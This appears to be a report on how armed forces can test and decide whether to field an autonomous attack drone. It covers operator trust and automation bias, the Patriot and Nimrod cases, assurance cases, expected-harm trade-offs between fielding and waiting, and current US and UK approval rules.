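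The early uses also have to resemble the later ones. A cautious commander would begin on empty steppe in good weather, and a clean record there would justify more decisions only in similar conditions. The software also has to stay the same between batches, but the developers will want to retrain it on the first real images that come back, which would probably improve the recogniser but leave the updated version without a track record.

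## Operators' trust in a system they have never used

If a person confirms the drone's targets during its first weeks in service, the number of wrongful attacks depends partly on how well that person can tell when the drone is wrong. Tate's definition of trustworthiness requires that people use a system correctly, but nobody has yet seen whether they will do so with a new system.

### When to follow the drone

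Users have calibrated trust when they rely on a system as much as its performance in each situation warrants. Over-reliance is following the system when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting or not using it when it is right. Psychologists call the tendency to over-rely on machines automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong instruction, and errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a program's advice despite evidence that it is good.

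Suppose the drone makes 1,000 decisions, proposes an attack each time, and needs a crew member's approval. The table uses invented figures.

| | Crew approves | Crew refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone is right | 931 (95%) | 49 (5%), missed targets | 980 |
| Drone is wrong | 12 (60%), wrongful attacks | 8 (40%) | 20 |

The team makes 61 errors (12 wrongful attacks and 49 missed tanks), a rate of 6.1 per cent, which is three times the drone's own 2 per cent. But wrongful attacks fall from 20 to 12. Whether the crew improves on the drone alone therefore depends on how much worse a wrongful attack is than a missed tank, which the team's overall error rate does not show.

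If the drone is wrong with probability e and the crew approves a share a of its wrong proposals, the rate of wrongful attacks is e × a. With e at 2 per cent, the crew can approve at most 5 per cent of the wrong proposals if the team is to meet the limit of one in 1,000, but this crew approves 60 per cent.

Testers have to compare reliance with performance case by case, because overall rates don't show whether a crew rejected the right proposals. This crew approved 94.3 per cent of all proposals, close to the drone's success rate of 98 per cent, so a commander who saw only the approval rate might think the crew's trust was well calibrated. But a crew that approved the same share at random would let through about 19 of the 20 wrongful attacks.

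In its intended role, the drone attacks without confirmation, so the crew's reliance on it shows in when they launch it and where they draw the area. Over-reliance means launching it in conditions where it is wrong too often.

### No experience to learn from

People adjust their trust in a system as they use it. Before that, they rely on its reputation, their training and similar technology they know, according to Razin and Alexander (2024). *Developing AI Trust* also reports that the public tends to trust new technology too much at first, and that this trust can collapse after a serious failure.

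A little experience with the drone may not teach a crew about its faults. If the drone is wrong in 1 per cent of its decisions, ten times the limit, a crew that watches 50 decisions in training has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no mistake. A crew that sees none will reasonably conclude that the drone usually works, but will not have learned where it fails. The more reliable a system is, the less its users learn about its faults from ordinary use, so trainers have to show crews the failures that testers found.

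In an annex to its white paper, the European Defence Agency describes a fictional operator who is using a drone's autonomous attack mode in the field for only the third time. She knows that the mode cannot tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar vehicles, so she keeps it off while the drone passes over her own troops. Enemy armoured carriers are approaching in a cloud of dust, and she has little idea how well the mode tracks fast vehicles in such conditions. A fellow operator has just lost the signal during a manual attack, so she switches to autonomous mode to attack one of the carriers. Her video cuts out, and a teammate watching from another drone tells her that the carrier has stopped.

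The decision turned out well, but that does not show that her trust was calibrated, because with the information she had, she might have made the same choice with a drone that usually loses its target in dust.

### What trust measures can establish

Razin and Alexander cite a review that found more than 60 proposed measures of trust in AI and autonomous systems. They report that most are questionnaires and that their reliability and validity vary widely. Researchers have also published more than 100 definitions of trust in technology, so two questionnaires may measure different things.

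A questionnaire can establish what people consciously think of a system. The simplest questionnaires give one score for trust, while others score its components separately and so can distinguish doubts about a drone's competence from doubts about its compliance with the rules. Short questionnaires are suitable for repeated use during a mission, and longer ones can be given before and after it. But a soldier who rates their trust in the drone at six out of seven may still check every target. Judging whether that rating is too high also requires knowing how well the drone performs.

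Observed reliance is what people do with the system, such as how often they approve, override or double-check its proposals. Testers can use it to fill in the table above if they know which proposals were wrong. It does not show why people relied on the system. An overworked crew may approve a target because it has no time to check it. Razin and Alexander also cite experiments in which people in simulated emergencies followed robots that they did not trust.

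Testers can also ask users to predict the system's errors, by showing a crew recorded scenes and asking whether the recogniser will get each one right. This is the most direct way to check, before first use, whether the crew knows where the drone fails. If the recogniser is right in 90 scenes out of 100, someone who always predicts success will be right 90 per cent of the time without knowing any of its weaknesses. Testers should therefore compare how often the crew predicts failure in the ten scenes the recogniser gets wrong with how often it does so in the other 90. A crew that does well in a classroom may still approve the same bad targets under fire, so testers also need to observe how much it relies on the recogniser.

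The 60 live trials can't measure over-reliance, because they will contain only about one wrong proposal on average if the drone is wrong 2 per cent of the time. Testers therefore have to plant wrong proposals in a simulator. If crews refused all of 59 planted errors, testers could say with 95 per cent confidence that crews approve fewer than 5 per cent of errors of that kind. The planted errors would have to resemble the drone's real ones, because a crew that notices a bus may still miss an ambulance covered in mud. They would also have to be fairly rare, because people who expect errors look harder for them.

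### Breast-screening software

Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms (breast X-rays) works much like a drone that needs confirmation, because the program makes a suggestion and a radiologist decides. In one early experiment, *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 selected cases, 31 of them from women who developed cancer after a negative screening. With the software, the radiologists identified 42.1 per cent of the cancers instead of 32.2 per cent, but they also recalled 23.9 per cent of the women without cancer instead of 16.9 per cent.

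Tate noted that the benefit of such programs did not appear in ordinary clinics. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, compared 495,818 American mammograms that radiologists read with the software to 129,807 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3 per cent of cancers with the software and 87.3 per cent without it. Of women without cancer, they correctly cleared 91.6 per cent with it and 91.4 per cent without it. In both groups they found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women screened.

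The 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software had a detection rate of 83.3 per cent with it and 89.6 per cent without it. Over-reliance could explain this through errors of omission, because earlier research had found that radiologists were more likely to dismiss a visible lesion if the software had not marked it. But Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result, which comes from a subgroup in a study that did not randomly assign the software to readings.

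Cancer was also much rarer in the clinics, where it was present in only about 0.5 per cent of mammograms, compared with 26 per cent of the cases in the experiment. Even on the most optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women screened, the software would help radiologists find one extra cancer while making 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. Radiologists who have correctly dismissed thousands of false marks may well dismiss the true one too.

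Newer software has done better. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 105,934 women. Between screenings, cancer appeared in 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 per 1,000 with the standard method, in which two people read each image. The trial took place in a real screening programme, so it measured how the radiologists and the software performed together, at the rate of cancer found in ordinary screening.

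### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

The largest experiment on automation bias in a military task tested the general public. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own armed forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and some or all of the aircraft's features hidden.

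In most rounds, participants then saw a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters randomly varied whether the suggestion was correct. They also varied whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still undergoing it.

Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated chance of switching was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a little more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn see this as beginners' overconfidence, in which people know enough to trust AI but not enough to recognise its limits. A crew that has just finished a short course on the drone could be at this stage.

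Reading that the AI had been extensively tested made people less than two percentage points more likely to switch, though the effect was larger among those who already trusted AI. Telling crews that the drone has passed its tests may therefore change their behaviour very little, although a sentence in an online survey is much weaker than a week of training.

Switching is also an imperfect measure of over-reliance, because people also switch when good advice leads them to correct a mistake. A further analysis provides better evidence of calibration than the switching rate, because it separates switches that corrected mistakes from those that introduced them. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of switches that were corrections rose from about 50 per cent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most.

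Horowitz and Kahn argue that the public is a reasonable stand-in for the junior personnel who identify aircraft. This is plausible for recognising shapes quickly. But soldiers also have drills, orders and commanders, which seem to have mattered more than personal attitudes to technology in the best-known military case.

### Patriot missiles in 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system can identify and attack incoming missiles by itself while its crew supervises. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Razin and Alexander, the operators had time to realise that the tracks were not missiles and stop the attacks, but they had been trained to trust the system.

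Kahn and colleagues trace this trust to the choices of the Army, which made automatic engagement the default in its guidance and emphasised rote drills over judgment in its training. Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War also encouraged crews to trust it. Requiring human approval did not prevent the error in some of the 2003 incidents, when the system was in a semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track. Over-reliance was only part of the cause, since a 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, also blamed the displays and the software.

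The crews were confident in Patriot partly because it intercepted all nine ballistic missiles that it engaged in 2003, but this did not show how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile. Before the war, the Army had tested Patriot with a few intercepts of aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated ones. Friendly aircraft then flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features that the tests had lacked. If 20,000 of those sorties came within a battery's view, two shootdowns would be a rate of one in 10,000, far too low for a few hundred trials to reveal.

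Teaching crews to be sceptical has risks too. The US Navy trains the crews of Aegis, a similar system on warships, to rely more on their own judgment. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its Aegis system correctly showed a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one.

### The Pentagon's centre for calibrated trust

There is little experimental evidence about autonomous weapons and the people who use them. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviewed 45 studies on the subject, and more than half were position papers, which argue a case without new data.

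The Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 to develop better methods. The Potomac Officers Club reported that the center's initial funding was about $20 million. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*, there were no established standards for measuring calibrated trust at the time.

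An Army laboratory working for the centre collected data from 114 soldiers at six events, which ranged from a tabletop wargame to live fire with armed drones and four-legged robots. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, describe a questionnaire they wrote for this work because existing ones did not account for the particular stresses of battle. The questions included whether soldiers would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering a flank. When the team analysed the answers, the questions did not group together as questions about trust should. The team concluded that this version might not measure trust clearly and that some questions were confusing.

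In the live-fire event, the team divided 18 soldiers into three groups whose drones were meant to perform with different levels of success. This design could have shown whether trust follows performance, but all three drones broke and the exercise ended. The soldiers learned something about the drones' reliability, but the paper does not report whether their trust fell accordingly. The team was still analysing its data, including recordings of soldiers planning and carrying out missions.

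In April 2025 the centre also published a guidebook by Andrew Mellinger and three colleagues on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, which covers both the system's trustworthiness and operators' trust (*CaTE guidebook publication details and scope*, 2026). *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025), published that August, gives advice on preparing data. It appears to be the centre's latest publication, and it is unclear whether the centre still operates. Mezzacappa and colleagues expected future funding to pay for the rest of their analysis.

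### Do explanations help?

Razin and Alexander call it a myth that transparency about how an AI system reaches its decisions automatically increases operators' trust. Transparency about a bad system ought to reduce their trust in it.

Research gives reasons to doubt that explanations help operators calibrate their trust. Users seldom examine each explanation critically and tend to form a general impression of whether to trust the system. Even an empty explanation can reassure them, and an oversimplified one can lead them to trust the system too much or too little. Reading explanations also adds to operators' workload, which can make them rely on the system because they have no time to do anything else.

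Suppose the drone's screen outlines the part of the image that most influenced the recogniser. When the recogniser mistakes a drainpipe on a tractor for a gun barrel, the outline surrounds the drainpipe. A careful crew member might look closely and see the error, but a hurried one might see an outline around something long and thin and approve the attack with more confidence than they would have had without the outline.

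Testers can find out which happens by filling in the approval table twice, once with the outline and once without. The explanation helps if crews approve fewer wrong proposals and about as many right ones. If they approve more of both, the explanation has increased trust without improving calibration.

An estimate of how well the drone is likely to perform in the present conditions would probably be more useful than an account of its reasoning. The European Defence Agency thinks such an estimate would have helped the operator facing the dust cloud, provided it did not distract or overload her. Razin and Alexander also find strong evidence that people who can predict how a system will behave have better-calibrated trust in its abilities. But the estimate is only as good as the tests behind it. If nobody has tested the drone in dust, a figure of 90 per cent on the screen would be a guess, and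 a warning about the missing tests would serve the first crews better.

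## How partial evidence becomes a decision to field

The official deciding about the drone now has 60 live trials, thousands of simulated engagements, a legal review and some evidence about how crews use it. Tate, quoted by the Naval Postgraduate School, says that when evidence is this incomplete, armed forces can either field AI of unknown trustworthiness or limit themselves to what they can support with valid and compelling evidence.

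Assurance is justified confidence that a system is acceptable for a stated use. Engineers often set out the grounds for this confidence in an assurance case, which consists of the claim they want to establish, the observed evidence, and an argument explaining why the evidence supports the claim.

People tend to leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. "The drone passed 60 trials, so it is reliable enough" follows only if the trials were independent, the scorers noticed every wrongful attack, the range resembled the war, and an upper bound of 4.9 per cent on the failure rate is low enough. Writing these assumptions down makes it obvious that the last one is false.

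Britain's Ministry of Defence has long required a version of this called a safety case. Under its Defence Standard 00-56, this must be a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

### A short case for the drone

Suppose the service wants to claim that ordinary crews can lawfully use the drone against armoured vehicles on open steppe, with no more than one wrongful attack in 1,000 decisions. That claim depends on six smaller ones.

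| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests mainly on | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drone attacks only inside its marked area | Formal checks of the boundary software, flights under jamming | Tests | A false satellite signal could give the drone the wrong position |
| It makes at most one wrongful decision in 1,000 in simulated scenes | 20,000 simulated engagements without a wrongful attack | Simulation | Automatic scoring may miss errors |
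| The simulator contains everything that fools the recogniser | 60 live trials, comparisons with photographs | Judgement | Nobody may have thought of netting |
| Real missions will resemble the simulated ones | Planning scenarios, written limits on use | Judgement | The enemy will adapt |
| Crews draw the area properly | Sessions with ordinary crews in a simulator | Tests | Crews may behave differently under fire |
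| The attacks will be lawful | Legal review, a ban on launches near civilians | Judgement | Reports of where civilians are may be out of date |

The weakest part of the case is the claim that the simulator leaves out nothing important. The 60 live trials are the main check on this claim, but a drone with ten times the permitted error rate would still pass all of them more often than not. Suppose an assessor is 80 per cent sure that the claim is true. If the simulator does leave out something important, the case gives no reason to think that the drone meets its error limit. The case therefore supports at most 80 per cent confidence that the drone meets the limit, and another million simulated engagements would not raise that figure.

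Doubts about the separate claims also add up. If those doubts are independent, an assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the six claims should be only about 74 per cent sure that all six are true.

One remedy for partial evidence is to claim less about the system. If a person confirms every target, the recogniser's errors matter less, but the service then needs evidence that crews catch those errors. A case for fielding an AI agent would have to be limited to the kind of narrow claims that Richard and colleagues think testing could eventually support.

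### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent Nimrod Review of 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

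According to the review, the people who prepared the safety case assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years, and they treated the task as paperwork. BAE Systems left more than 40 per cent of the hazards open and more than 30 per cent unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss of the aircraft.

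The main criticism of assurance cases is that the people who write them may be biased towards finding the system safe. By the time somebody writes one for the drone, the service may have promised the drone to its brigades, and the writer may work for the manufacturer. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has argued that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. An impressive demonstration could make people complacent about a new drone, just as a 30-year record could with an older system.

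Supporters of assurance cases reply that independent reviewers should examine each case, and that everyone involved should search for reasons the claim could be false, which engineers call defeaters. Reviewers need more than formal independence. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, which according to the review supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. Reviewers of the drone would need the raw trial data, money for their own tests, and a superior other than the programme manager.

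A list of defeaters for the drone might include camouflage netting, trials all held in the same light, scorers who missed half the errors, and a software update after the last trial. For each one, the service would have to find evidence against it, restrict the drone's use so that the defeater no longer matters, or have a named official accept the risk in writing. This makes it harder to leave 40 per cent of the hazards open without anyone noticing, though it can't protect against a defeater nobody thinks of.

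Before the trials, the service could also write down which results would stop it from fielding the drone. If nobody can name such a result, the decision doesn't depend on the trials, and the assurance case is probably the kind of paperwork that Haddon-Cave described.

### Field now, wait, or field with limits

Even a good assurance case leaves the official uncertain, and delay has its own drawbacks. The official can compare the options by their expected harm, which is the harm in each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up across all outcomes.

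Suppose the service is already at war and the drone is one of two kinds. A good drone makes one wrongful decision in 1,000 and a bad one makes 30. Before the trials, the official thought the two kinds were equally likely. A good drone has a 94 per cent chance of passing all 60 trials and a bad one has a 16 per cent chance. After 60 clean trials, the probability that this drone is bad is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.94), or about 15 per cent.

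In unrestricted use, the drone makes 1,000 decisions a month, and each wrongful attack kills two people on average. A good drone therefore wrongly kills two people a month, and a bad one kills 60. Without the drone, enemy armour kills 12 more soldiers a month. The campaign will last six months, and three months of further tests would show whether this drone is good or bad. The service would then use a good drone without restrictions and withdraw a bad one.

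The official could also field the drone with limits while those tests go on. For three months, units could use it only on open steppe in clear weather, only against vehicles moving in military columns, and for no more than 500 decisions a month. With these limits, it would prevent only six of the 12 deaths a month. But it would make fewer mistakes in these easier conditions, with 0.5 wrongful decisions in 1,000 if it is good and 12 if it is bad.

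| Option | Deaths if the drone is good (85%) | Deaths if it is bad (15%) | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field now without limits | 12 | 216 | 43 |
| Test for three months, then decide | 42 | 72 | 47 |
| Field with limits during the tests, then decide | 25.5 | 90 | 35 |

Waiting is the worst choice, because the drone is probably good and 36 soldiers it could have saved would die during the delay. But waiting is only slightly worse than fielding without limits, and would be better if the drone saved ten soldiers a month instead of 12. Fielding with limits has the lowest expected harm when the probability that the drone is bad is between about 10 and 48 per cent. Below that range it is better to field without limits, and above it to wait.

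Nobody would know that the probability was 15 per cent, so the official might also check how much worse each option could be than the best one. Fielding without limits leads to 144 more deaths than waiting if the drone is bad, while waiting leads to 30 more deaths than fielding without limits if it is good. Limited fielding leads to at most 18 more deaths than the best option, whether the drone is good or bad, which is a stronger argument for it than the expected total.

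Waiting is also the worse choice when the extra tests could not change the decision. If a three-month delay allowed only another 60 trials on the same range, a drone whose faults never appear there would pass again, and the official would have learned almost nothing while 36 soldiers died. In peacetime, nobody dies because of a delay unless war comes sooner than the service expects, so longer testing is usually worthwhile.

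The example counts a soldier's death the same as a villager's. Many people would object, since soldiers accept some risk and villagers have not agreed to any. Counting each villager's death twice would raise the expected total for unrestricted fielding from 43 to 80, making it much worse than waiting. The calculation also applies only to lawful uses, so an official could not use a low expected total to justify an unlawful attack.

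### Stages, stopping rules and expiry dates

In staged fielding, a service starts with limited use and widens it as evidence comes in. Crews might at first confirm every target for a drone, then let it attack by itself on empty steppe, later near roads, and finally in forest. Confidence bootstrapping is one way to calculate how large each step can be.

Each stage also needs a rule for stopping. Suppose the service withdraws the drone after its second wrongful attack. In a month of limited use, with 500 decisions, a bad drone has a 98 per cent chance of triggering the rule and a good one has less than a 3 per cent chance. The service would usually discover a bad drone after one month instead of three, which would reduce total deaths in the bad case from 90 to about 78.

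A stopping rule works only if investigators recognise the wrongful attacks. If they identify half of them, the chance of stopping a bad drone within a month falls to 80 per cent. Monitoring therefore needs people and money from the start, and GAO's October audit suggests that some projects have not planned for it.

Monitoring the operating conditions also helps, because a change in them can show up before failures do. If planners expected netting in one decision in 100, and it appears in 20 of the first 200, the drone is operating outside the conditions that its assurance case covers. The service can act on that without waiting for a wrongful attack.

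Some evidence should expire. The trial results would apply until the developers change the recogniser. The estimate of how often each situation occurs might lapse after three months at the front, and the evidence about crews after a year, when many participants will have left. If nobody renews the evidence before it expires, the drone goes back to a more limited stage, without anyone having to notice that the evidence is out of date and persuade a busy headquarters to act. Expiry dates are especially useful for AI agents, whose behaviour can change without a new version number.

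After an update, testers can run the old and new recognisers on the same 20,000 recorded scenes and examine every scene where the answers differ. This takes little effort and can reveal that something has become worse, but it is much weaker evidence that nothing has, because the recordings may not include the kind of scene that the update affected. New live trials should therefore concentrate on what the developers changed and on whatever the assurance case depends on most. Urgent repairs are harder to handle, but if the current version is attacking ambulances, the service can return to requiring human confirmation while it tests the new version.

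### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It requires most such weapons to get approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

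Exempt weapons include systems that attack only targets an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks by striking objects such as missiles. The drone is not exempt, because its crew selects an area and a general class of target, and under the directive a class such as a model of tank does not count as a selected target. A drone with an autonomous mode would need the review even if crews confirmed each target at first. The service could field a version without that mode, but adding it later would require both approvals.

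Before fielding, the officials must verify that testers have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. They also check that crews can understand its controls, that a legal review is complete, and that somebody will monitor changes in the environment, the data and how people use the weapon. This is close to an assurance case, except that the directive lists the claims and leaves the service to argue for them.

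The directive sets no acceptable error rate. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected, and minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission. The directive explicitly rules out meeting this requirement with a weapon that never attacks. It makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but contains none itself. The three officials could therefore approve the drone with an upper bound of 4.9 per cent if they considered that acceptable.

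After initial operational testing, further changes to a system must be tested to ensure that they have not weakened critical safety features. If its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or likely countermeasures change substantially, the system needs a new senior review. Testers must also confirm that developers can reprogram the system quickly on new data. A service needs this ability to correct faults fast, but each use of it can make earlier test results obsolete.

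In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not mention the testing requirements, which are in a separate part of the directive. Under a newer law, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, the Secretary must tell the defence committees of Congress why a waiver was issued, which weapon it covers and how long it is likely to last. The notice is due within 30 days of the waiver, by which time a brigade could have made 1,000 decisions with the drone.

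In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. There is no clear public sign that the department has issued the update, so the 2023 text may still be in force. In a letter a week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid update could put American and allied troops at risk. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force.

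### British approvals

Under JSP 936, Britain's directive on dependable AI, each major defence organisation appoints a Responsible AI Senior Officer, and the projects with the greatest ethical risk need approval from more senior officials or ministers. The drone would also need a safety case and, because Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, an Article 36 legal review. After the Nimrod Review, the Ministry of Defence set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying separately from the people who buy and operate aircraft.

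A British official would probably see a more explicit argument than an American official would, because safety cases are an established part of the British process. But whoever writes the safety case still has to justify the limit of one wrongful attack in 1,000, and a case written mainly about crashes and fires could contain little about wrongful attacks on tractors.

### Thirty days for a new model

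The *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum of 9 January (Department of War, 2026), made speed the priority. Commercial AI models are to reach users within 30 days of public release, and this is to be a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The strategy lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" to remove, along with contracting, hiring and restrictions on data sharing. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute.

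Whether a testing rule is law has therefore become important, because the board cannot waive legal requirements. The law requires the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to send Congress a report on each major programme. The manual on testing AI is only department policy, and the board apparently could waive its requirements. Directive 3000.09 is also department policy but has its own waiver procedure, so its position is less clear. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the 2026 defence act requires a standard framework for assessing the department's AI models, and drafts of the 2027 act include provisions on autonomous weapons.

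Thirty days is long enough for a first screening, since a language model can answer thousands of automatically scored questions in a day. Testing how a headquarters works with the model takes longer. With one full staff exercise a day, testers could complete 30 before the deadline, and even if none produced a serious failure, the upper bound on the rate of serious failure would be 9.5 per cent. They would then have to begin again with the next model. That bound may be acceptable for a tool that condenses reports, since staff can check a summary against its source. It is much harder to accept for an agent that helps choose targets, and the strategy's Agent Network project covers everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

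Kane and Chaudhry argue that a short evaluation can defeat its own purpose, because operators stop trusting a model when nobody has worked out how it fails, and then work around it. They also report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. On 1 May, the department had increased the number of AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight, without adding evaluation staff or facilities to match.

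The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, combines rapid adoption with a requirement for assurance. AI for national security must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum defines reliability and robustness much as engineers do, but gives no number for either. It also orders standard testing methods within 120 days, and a plan for an AI test range if Congress provides the money.

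Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum does not identify an office responsible for assurance. This is a little harsh, because the memorandum does assign the testing methods to the Secretary of War, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence. But it doesn't specify who must be satisfied before a particular system is used. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* makes the related point that a standard is only as good as the means of verifying it.

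One clause requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The clause is meant to stop suppliers from cutting off troops who depend on their products. It should also help testers, because a supplier may not quietly replace the model they examined with another one.

### A smaller test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is supposed to be an independent check on all this. In May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered the office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, a Defense News article summarising GAO's June 2026 report. By September 2025 the number had risen to 45. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, after staying between 237 and 266 for the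 previous four years.

Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests, mergers or cancellation. Even so, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. These ratios are rough, because the posts include administrative staff and exclude military personnel. Staff told GAO they had more programmes than before, programmes outside their expertise, or both. A halt to work on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

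Oversight is thinnest for the fastest programmes. The "middle tier of acquisition" route skips many of the usual steps to field equipment quickly. By February 2026 the Director's office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 active efforts on this route, even though it had received $10.6 million in 2024 to expand that work. Its staff worry that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. If the drone took this route, Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing, but the office might never examine the results.

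GAO found an increased risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults, but it did not identify any weapon that had done so because of the cuts. Such evidence would be slow to appear, since people usually discover an undocumented fault only when the weapon fails in use.

### Speed and independent testing

The first argument for fielding systems quickly is that delay can lead to deaths. Hegseth summarised the case for speed in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Enemies also learn during the delay, so a drone that arrives after two years of tests may face decoys that its testers never saw. A commercial model that has passed a long evaluation may be less capable, and perhaps less safe, than the supplier's latest version. Real use also produces evidence that tests on a range cannot provide.

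These are good reasons to field some systems early. They are strongest where mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, or where the alternative is to leave troops undefended, as with weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a November memo meant to shorten the approvals for these weapons. But Hegseth's exchange of one risk for another works only if the weapon is good. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicles 30 times in 1,000 adds to the risk in operations, and the official cannot know whether this drone does so without testing it.

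The case for independent testing is that everyone else involved has a reason to be optimistic. The manufacturer wants the contract, the programme manager wants to keep to the schedule, and the brigade wants the drone. An independent tester is the most likely to ask what happens under netting, and finding out costs little compared with a fleet of drones that all share the same fault.

Testing could take less time than it does now. American programmes have cited problems found during tests as a cause of delay, but those problems already existed, and many would have been quicker to fix if testers had found them earlier. The think tank CNAS recommends putting operators alongside developers from early in a programme. It also suggests revising range safety rules that assume a crew on board, which could make trials of uncrewed systems more efficient. For the drone, more efficient trials would help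 more than a waiver, because they would both shorten the wait and improve the evidence.

In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations to bring the department's test policies closer to those of companies that develop complex products quickly, by involving testers and users from the start. The department agreed fully with seven and partly with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, which would require continuing feedback from users. As of March 2026, the department and the Air Force planned to revise their test policies by the end of the year, and the Army by the end of 2027. The changes that would give testers a say in acquisition strategies across all programmes are due in January 2028.
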